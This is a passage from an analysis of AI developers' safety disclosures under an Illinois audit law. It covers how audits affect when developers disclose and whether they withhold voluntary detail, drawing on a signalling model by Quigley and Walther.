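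The timing of disclosure also depends on whether a developer can respond to an audit. The sellers in the example couldn't answer the inspector. A developer that can publish further evidence after a bad audit loses less by staying silent beforehand, but has a strong reason to speak once the report arrives. Illinois allows 30 days before publication, which gives the developer some time to prepare a reply, but not enough to assemble evidence that takes months.

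Crowding out affects only what developers are free to withhold. The Illinois act requires risk summaries with or without an audit, so audits shouldn't make those disappear. The act only encourages developers to go beyond industry best practice, and they might drop this extra detail if they expect an audit. In Quigley and Walther's more general model, the best senders tend to stay silent when they gain little from looking excellent instead of merely good, and to disclose when they gain a lot. This suggests that a developer that only needs an auditor's approval would have little reason to add anything, while one that sells its models as the safest available would still want to show how much safer they are.
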